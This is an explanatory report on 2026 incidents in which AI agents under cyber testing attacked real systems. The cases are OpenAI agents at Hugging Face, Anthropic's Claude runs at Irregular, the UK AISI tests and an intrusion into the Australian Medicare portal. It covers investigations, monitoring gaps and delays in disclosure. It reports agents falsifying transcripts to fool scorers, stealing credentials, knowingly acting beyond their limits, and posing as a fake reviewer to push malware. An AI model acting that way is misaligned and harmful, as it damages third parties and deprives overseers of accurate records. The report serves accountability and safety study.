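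Wijk and colleagues examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found no deliberate messages. But judging from a sample that an AI model selected, more than 90 percent came from agents trying to cheat on cyber tasks, and less than 5 percent looked like ordinary requests for software. The server's outgoing connections may not have looked suspicious, but at least by 20 July, anyone who read a page of names in this part of its cache would have seen almost nothing but entries from these attempts to cheat.

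Each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts covers one agent run and includes the agent's raw reasoning. Most are very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Three million tokens is a little over two million words, which would take about a month of working days to read.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance because it had asked the computer for the date. Suppose an agent sees 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 260. Spacing the steps evenly puts step 230 at 14:05. But if step 201 took eight minutes, step 230 happened at about 14:09.

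To test the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. A search window of five minutes either side, as in the pump case, would therefore usually be wide enough to match these transcripts to another party's log. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and are easy to estimate from one another. Where known times were sparse, an estimate could be hours off, and the worst error was about nine hours. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions when the investigators asked, so at least some of the missing information still existed.

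### From 285 selected transcripts to a wider search

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or the Modal sandbox. This is a sensible way to start responding to an incident, but it finds runs that resemble the intrusion the searcher already knows about. That makes it a poor basis for judging how common a behaviour was or what else the agents were doing.

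The investigators asked for broader data and, on their second visit, measured how much they were missing. They drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the Hugging Face attack, and could find who wrote only three of those 15 in their transcripts. With so few messages, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 45 percent. OpenAI searched again and found who wrote six of the 15. It then searched for the source of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Because such searches miss some matches, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent, which means the investigators had been studying the attack without about 70 percent of the activity.

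For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by "zz". This gave 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what the attack looked like, and an outsider can state it and judge what it would miss.

On the third visit, the investigators could follow a request from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it, and work out the order of the agents' joint projects. After the second visit, they had been unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They had also mistaken "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up on the board, for a phase of some project. It was part of the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Only on the third visit did they learn that some agents had falsified parts of their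 own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed completely.

A report based on the first set of data would have been accurate about its own limits, as the investigators' early drafts were, but it could not have listed what was missing. OpenAI deserves some credit because it could have published the weaker version but chose to provide more data.

### Tracing a hundred messages

The investigators then checked the new set in the same way. They drew 100 random messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and could not trace one. For the other six, it found the agent that was probably responsible but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing a section lost when the agent's computing environment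 was reset. (The report's table gives reasons for seven messages, so it probably counts one of them twice.)

The 99 messages with a known author suggest that the set includes nearly all the agents that produced the board's traffic, and the 93 with a known action suggest that it includes somewhat over 90 percent of what those agents did there.

A sample of 100 leaves room for chance. Suppose the search had found 90 of 100. The usual 95 percent interval for a proportion, by a method called Wilson's, is

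(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share found, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, this gives 0.885 ± 0.060, or roughly 83 to 94 percent. The actual result of 93 gives about 86 to 97 percent, and 99 gives about 95 to just under 100. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, which is a little stronger than this sample can support by itself. But even the low ends of these intervals are far above the 30 percent of the earlier set.

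The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the AI agent wrongly matched a message to a transcript, the result is too high, and a larger sample would not correct it. The check also compares the transcripts only with the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board could be missing from both. The agents also communicated through other channels, including files on an outside service, though the investigators' scans suggest that these channels carried only a small minority of the communication.

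### Falsified transcripts and a late copy

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contain tool records that the agents falsified. These records show one command or result, but the computer did something else. The agents falsified them to get past the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check their methods.

This weakens the transcript, which is the best record of an agent's actions. A transcript is still good evidence of what the model wrote, because the harness stores that text directly. It is weaker evidence of what happened next, because the harness only copies what the tools return, and the agents had learned to interfere with that. In the pump case, such an agent might have put an invented confirmation number in its transcript, and the supplier could have exposed it by searching its own database. So a shared identifier also helps test whether a transcript is true,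 provided the agent could not reach the other party's record. Hugging Face's server logs could provide this test for commands that reached its systems, but the investigators' two main sources both came from OpenAI's side.

There are good reasons not to discard the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as making a command return "SPOOFTEST" instead of "REAL". The transcripts recorded the steps the agents had to take to prepare each one, and the agents discussed the work openly on the board. They also showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning.

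But the 7 percent figure is a minimum, because the AI models that searched for falsifications missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. Successful large-scale falsification might also leave nothing for a reader to find. Wijk and colleagues reply that this would be a big step up from the tests they saw, and that they would have expected to find intermediate cases. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if their search would have recognised those cases.

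There is a similar doubt about the board, because agents may have altered it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They had obtained administrator credentials for the package server by 13 July and, according to OpenAI, had administrator rights on the cluster of machines that ran it by 19 July. With that access, they could probably have deleted or edited messages, and a cache is not designed to reveal tampering. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not check that day. The tracing exercise could not detect deletions either, because it drew its messages from the copy, which would not include any deleted earlier.

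### AI agents reading the logs

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's safety filters interfered with the work at first, a problem Hugging Face had also had with hosted models, until OpenAI gave the investigators access without the filters.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to follow and often buried the important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. No human researcher had enough time to do the analysis, but Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable one who did would have avoided most of these errors.

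The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and described the change as a routine diagnostic. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the board. Semafor explains that the board was the unauthorised message board, so the approval came from the other attackers.

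GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, a writer who is apparently one of the investigators saw no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage from the models, thought the overall story was sound, and expected this kind of work to get harder. One check would be to have another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts, though that model might share some of the same faults.

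This matters more for some findings than for others. A plain text search can establish which transcripts mention the board without relying on a model's judgment. To study the agents' motives, however, the investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. The model classified 97 as wanting to learn about the scorer or get access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution or the records of earlier runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60 and solutions or earlier records for roughly 30. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

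These numbers are consistent with both sides of the dispute over whether the agents were stealing answers, although they are better evidence that the scorer was the main target. Many agents were working on exercises that had no honest solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

They also searched every transcript for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did. One agent recognised a massive security breach at Hugging Face and considered whether it could notify someone, but concluded there was no user to tell. The search may have missed a few cases, but OpenAI evidently couldn't rely on the agents to report one another.

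### Access by consent or by law

Some readers of the investigation thought OpenAI had restricted the investigators far too much. The three investigators had a few days and a fixed list of questions, and could not run the model that did most of the damage. They had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. Critics also objected to the word "independent", because OpenAI could redact the text and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. Most of this criticism was aimed at OpenAI rather than the investigators.

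Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent, and no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. It can demand an airline's records, and the airline cannot veto its findings.

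MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition letter calling for a government investigation assisted by independent auditors. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about a planned subcommittee inquiry. He asked 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

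Wijk and colleagues defend voluntary access on practical grounds. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and a company that regrets letting investigators in may not do it again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR had firmer terms for its earlier Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which the participating companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control".

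The defence is persuasive about July 2026, when no investigator with legal powers was available and the public would otherwise have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' reasoning. It's less persuasive as a plan for the future because, as the investigators themselves admit, someone who needs the company's goodwill will think about it when choosing words. A legal right of access would remove that need.

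With legal powers, the investigators could have extended the dates to May, covered OpenAI's handling of its alerts, and compared Hugging Face's server logs with OpenAI's transcripts, but they still could not have recovered activity lost in resets or made the transcripts shorter. Air-accident investigators also have flight recorders, which the law requires aircraft to carry and which survive most crashes. A similar body for AI would have to work with whatever logs the developer had chosen to keep, unless the law also specified what to record.

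### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, the day before it settled the terms with OpenAI, METR published a more ambitious plan. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to systematically track incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

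Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could supply the basic facts sooner. The August investigation was clearly the narrower kind.

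| What METR proposed | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly as a reader of logs; no access to the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with somewhat over 90 percent of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
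| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

METR's case for doing this routinely rests partly on the 44 incidents documented in its Frontier Risk Report, in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from sandboxes or gave themselves extra privileges, while others made up results or tried to cover their tracks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and by how much it did to avoid detection. An agent may knowingly go far beyond its limits but do little to hide it, and a developer is much more likely to discover that sort of incident.

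The 44 incidents show that the behaviour isn't confined to one company. They can't be used to work out how often it happens, because nobody has published the number of agent runs they came from, and METR could count only incidents that somebody had noticed.

The count also doesn't show why the agents behaved as they did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on model forensics, argues that a harmful action alone doesn't establish that a model has harmful aims. When researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. The Hugging Face transcripts partly explain the agents' behaviour, since many agents wrote that they knew the attack was out of scope and continued. How the internal research model came to reason like that depends on its training. To investigate this the way METR proposes, investigators would need to run the model, and OpenAI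 would first have to decrypt it and give them access.

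## Cyber tests by Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute that reached outside systems

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cyber tests to see whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Unlike OpenAI's investigators, who were studying a known attack, Anthropic had no victim, complaint or alert to start from.

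### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 runs on Thursday 23 July. It thought Claude could have reached the internet in these runs, and used AI agents to search them for signs that Claude had got online from environments that should have been closed. Suspicious transcripts turned up the same day, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had found three incidents, involving six runs. It notified the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

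The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months earlier. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after thirty days, as the developer did in one version of the pump case, the records of the April runs would have been gone and perhaps nobody would ever have found out.

All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company online with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. This is similar to the pump case, except that Claude broke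 into a system, while the purchasing agent only filled in a form. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

The remaining incident left more traces with outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude used to get further into that company's systems. PyPI's automated defences detected the attack and removed the package after about an hour. But PyPI's records would have contained an account registered with a free email address, and probably nothing that pointed to an AI test. The package name was in both the transcript and PyPI's records, so it could link the two, but nobody knew to look for a match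 until Anthropic read the transcript.

Anthropic thinks it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. It also says that it and the contractor that ran the test environments could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had seen these transcripts. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

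Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A review of a random 5 percent of runs has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of including at least one of six particular runs. Two of the three incidents consisted of a single run each, and each of those runs would have a 5 percent chance of being included.

### Six real cases and 141 false alarms

Screening every run avoids that problem but produces false alarms. Suppose a program flags all six real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of 141,000 harmless runs. (Anthropic's July post gives no error rate, so this one is invented.) It would flag 141 harmless runs, and only 6 of its 147 flags, about 4 percent, would be real.

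In general, the share of flags that are real is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of runs that are real cases, s is the share of real cases the program flags, and f is the share of harmless runs it flags. When real cases are this rare, the answer depends mostly on how f compares with r. Here r is about 1 in 23,500, so the program could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 23,500 if half its flags were to be real.

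For a single search, 4 percent is good enough. If each flagged run takes two hours to check, 147 of them would take one person about seven weeks, or a team of twenty about two days. That rate is harder to tolerate in a monitor that runs all the time, because reviewers tire of false alarms. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives.

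In cyber tests, the false alarm rate may be far above 0.1 percent. Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environments, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks that models are supposed to carry out. A tool that flagged half of all harmless runs would produce 70,500 false alarms for six real cases. Irregular also found that the incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A reviewer who read only the first part of each transcript would have missed most of them.

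This describes the difficulty fairly, but it doesn't excuse much. Attacks are normal in a hacking test, but connections from a sealed environment to the public internet are not, so the pump case's simple rule of raising an alarm on any outside connection should produce few false alarms here. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec, who thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before offering tests to customers.

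Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is closed. They should also tell their monitor what the exercise allows, so that it looks for actions outside those limits rather than for attacks in general.

### The incident that the first search missed

In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried eight times to leave the task but couldn't. It then found an outside party's machine, used a password stored there to gain administrator access, and viewed one person's personal information.

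Anthropic discovered this in August, about seven months after it happened. The July search had missed a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including this one, and staff found them only while gathering material for METR. Testing the search on the 141,006 runs could not have revealed the gap, because the January run was not among them. OpenAI's data also turned out to be incomplete when outsiders needed it.

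Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. Even if Claude had wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of those, it would have raised about 9,200 false alarms, compared with the seven runs in the four incidents.

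The wider search found the four incidents again and no others of "similar or worse severity", though there may have been milder ones. Finding all four is some evidence that the method works, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that a company's legal duty to report an incident starts only when the company knows about it, and that few other developers could afford a search like this.

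METR is now investigating all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are allowed to share confidential information with it.

### Why Anthropic changed its account of the model's reasons

In July Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what Claude believed. In September the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's statements about itself.

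The change came mostly from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to other copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence that a system was real only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system but rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

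Anthropic also restarted the model from just before it committed to uploading the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of continuations, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it went on acting outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. It gave up that route only when the tool output included a plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of cases.

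These experiments are replays with edited evidence and simulated tool results, so they can't prove what caused the original action. But they suggest that the model's stated belief is a weak explanation for what it did. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, but found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest.

This affects discovery as well as motive. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation misled them too, but they caught the other incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, although, as with OpenAI's improved monitor, the company tested them on incidents it already knew about. A network log has the advantage that the model's claims do not change what it records.

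The September account also reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at the real company. The July post, which Anthropic published six days after finding the incidents, had mentioned only the theft of credentials and access to the database. A faster notice is more useful to the victim, but its description of the damage may be incomplete.

### Irregular's position between competing developers

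All four incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients. Anthropic could search only its own runs, but Irregular could compare how different developers' models behaved in the same test.

Irregular ran the environments, so it was the obvious party to keep their network logs. It reviewed "all relevant logs" after a customer raised the problem. Anthropic had transcripts. It said both companies could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that their records overlapped. On the day Anthropic published, an Irregular spokesperson told Axios (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026) that the contractor's own investigation was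 still under way.

Both companies say they thought the network was closed. Anthropic had told Claude that it was, and Irregular writes that it left internet access available unintentionally. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies in one passage and to a misconfiguration in another. If it was a misunderstanding, one company might have known about the connection while the other assumed there wasn't one, whereas neither need have known about a misconfiguration. Anthropic says neither company was aware of the problem before the July review, but Irregular's first lesson is to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers, which suggests that communication was at least part of the problem. A network log would show the same open connection in either case, so responsibility depends, as in the pump case, on the contract and on what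 the test's specification required.

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic's search, which in turn led OpenAI to learn of another incident involving its own models. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during one of its tests. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August.

Irregular explains that models from several customers attacked the same real domain, whose name matched that of the test's fictional company. The engineers had checked the name but missed the domain, which wasn't widely known. The instructions gave internal addresses for the simulated target, and most runs stayed within them. The owner of the real domain might have seen a series of similar break-ins, but its server logs were unlikely to show that competing developers' models were responsible. Attributing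 each break-in to a developer required records of which customer's model Irregular was testing at the time.

Irregular hasn't used those records to publish a total. In its post later in August, it called the cases "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single evaluation scenario. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's account, which says the three incidents it disclosed in July each involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several intrusions one incident. He also complained that an outside reader couldn't disprove anything in the post, because it has no dates and no criteria for checking the promised improvements.

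Some of the criticism of Irregular goes too far. Woodward argues that its explanations for the matching name are incompatible: a human oversight, an obscure domain, and the risk that new domains appear after a test is designed. The first two are compatible, because a person can overlook an obscure website. The Record also reports that Irregular didn't say whether anyone had notified the affected parties, but Irregular says in the post that it made sure they were notified.

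The lack of a count is a more serious problem. Irregular writes that, out of respect for its customers' own processes, it waited for them to comment publicly. As a contractor, it may well owe them confidentiality, but as a result each developer decided when to tell the public about its own part, and Irregular, the only company that could add the parts together, gave no total.

### Meta's disclosure and the missing dates

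Meta's case became public in the week after Anthropic's post. One of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, and an Irregular spokesperson attributed the breach to the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, according to EDRM. On 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) counted Meta among the three affected developers. Irregular may have told Meta at about the time it told OpenAI. Neither Semafor nor The Record reports who discovered the breach or when it happened, so the delay between the breach and its disclosure is unknown.

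Both reports name Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as the affected customers. Neither mentions a Google case, so they offer no evidence of how Google found out or how long it took.

| Case | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, three incidents | Earliest in April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Claude, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September |
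| OpenAI models at Irregular | No date in OpenAI's account | Irregular, by 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta model at Irregular | No date in the two reports | No finder named in the two reports | By 7 August |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | 25–28 July | The institute, 28 July | 4 August |

A person familiar with the matter also told Semafor that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them. This should make an outside connection easier to recognise as a fault. But Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and in those tests a monitor has to distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones.

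### How the UK AI Security Institute caught its own tests

In late July, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve exercises on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

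AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the evaluation team began checking the agent's work, and it found that the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, it reviewed all the runs through automated scans and expert reading.

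The alert was partly luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's network restrictions. Tor hides the sender's address from the website at the other end, but the sender's own network can often detect Tor. If the agent had connected to GitHub directly, the traffic might have looked like the downloads that AISI had allowed. AISI had no live monitoring designed for this evaluation, and it acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

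People on the receiving end also noticed something wrong, unlike the two organisations that Anthropic's tests reached. A maintainer refused the code change, and a member of the public examined it in an isolated environment and warned that it contained malware. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the agent denied this and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who supported it. The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The people on GitHub could discover that the code was malicious, but fake identities and Tor traffic gave them little chance of tracing it to a British government test. AISI had the transcripts, which should contain what the agent wrote before it edited the public version.

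OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so both models' requests could have appeared to come from the same account. AISI had a transcript for each model, but an outsider would have struggled to tell the models apart, as at Hugging Face.

The small number of runs helped too. If a program with the invented 0.1 percent false-alarm rate screened AISI's 122 runs and caught all ten real cases, it would produce about 0.1 false alarms, so nearly every flag would be real. The ten cases shouldn't be read as a general rate of misbehaviour, though, because AISI had switched off safety filters and left the internet open, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits.

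AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and published its report the next day. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and helped it inform the users the agents had contacted. Removing the material protected other people from it but also took evidence off public pages, so outsiders depend more on AISI's account and any copies GitHub kept. AISI plans a review by METR and is auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed. The audit is sensible because an agent that never used Tor might not have set off an alert.

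## The Australian Medicare portal: 84 days between intrusion and notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August while searching old transcripts and told Australia in September. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, had noticed nothing before OpenAI's email.

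The agent was in an internal test in which models looked up answers to questions about Australia. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that it had to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Public statistics should have been enough, but the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* reports that the portal blocked the agent several times before it found a way in.

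| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the intrusion in a review of old runs | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive meets Australia's deputy prime minister | 75 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency | 89 |
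| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 93 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 98 |

The figure of 84 days comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and it seems to combine the San Francisco date of the intrusion with the Australian date of the notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which follows emails and text messages that the government released in November, gives all times in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The agent got in at around 4 or 5am on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, when it was still 9 September there. The gap was therefore just under 83 days. One day hardly matters for judging the delay, but an investigator who searched a server log for 18 June, Canberra time, would have found no trace of the intrusion.

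### The 54 days before discovery

OpenAI had its own record of the run all along, but nobody had read it closely enough to notice the intrusion. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, Australian time, after a retrospective review that Information Age says covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, 32 days after the agent entered the Medicare portal. If this prompted its review, as it prompted Anthropic's, then OpenAI spent about 32 days with no particular reason to look and 22 days preparing or carrying out the search. The second period is easier to excuse. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), by October OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised processors, costing more than US$500,000 a day, to search around 50 petabytes of data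 for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

A live monitor could have shortened the first period, but only if it read what the agent was sending to the site or writing in its reasoning. The pump case's rule of flagging any outside connection would have been useless here, because the agent was supposed to use the web. An egress log would have shown an agent looking for health statistics connecting to a government site that publishes them.

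OpenAI says it now has such a monitor. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. This is only one case, described by OpenAI itself, but it suggests that the company could have discovered and reported the Medicare intrusion much faster.

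### The 30 days before notice

OpenAI had found the intrusion by 11 August, so the 30-day delay that followed depended on its decisions. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes its first explanation, that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon gave much the same reason at the hearing but no longer defended it. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

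Some checking was necessary, because a search of billions of runs produces false alarms and an agent may describe a break-in that didn't happen. But a first notice needs only enough evidence to justify asking the affected party to check its own system. Anthropic had notified its three organisations within four days of starting its search, and OpenAI itself had contacted Hugging Face before working out what had happened.

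The wait also left the flaw open. OpenAI's email describes a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Between 11 August and 10 September, OpenAI knew about the flaw but Services Australia didn't, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that AI has cut the usual time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is even roughly right, a month was ample time for someone who found the flaw to exploit it.

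The delay could also have destroyed evidence. If Services Australia kept the portal's web logs for 60 days (an invented figure), the entries for 19 June would have been deleted on 18 August, after OpenAI found the intrusion but more than three weeks before its email arrived.

OpenAI also had a chance to tell the government in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles on 1 September, three weeks after the discovery and nine days before the email. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying Guardian reporting, says critics have faulted OpenAI for not raising the matter at that meeting. OpenAI can hardly argue that it had no way to reach a senior minister, whether or not Altman knew about the intrusion by then.

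### A mailbox that staff read once a day

OpenAI sent its notice to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. The five-paragraph email named the Medicare statistics service, described what the model had done, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

The email first described the matter as "a security vulnerability" that OpenAI had identified while reviewing its models' activity. This was accurate, but the more urgent news came later in the email: OpenAI's own model had already used the vulnerability to break in. An agency that receives a vulnerability report will first test whether the flaw exists, and Services Australia did so. On 14 September its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, told other executives that staff were investigating "a potential vulnerability".

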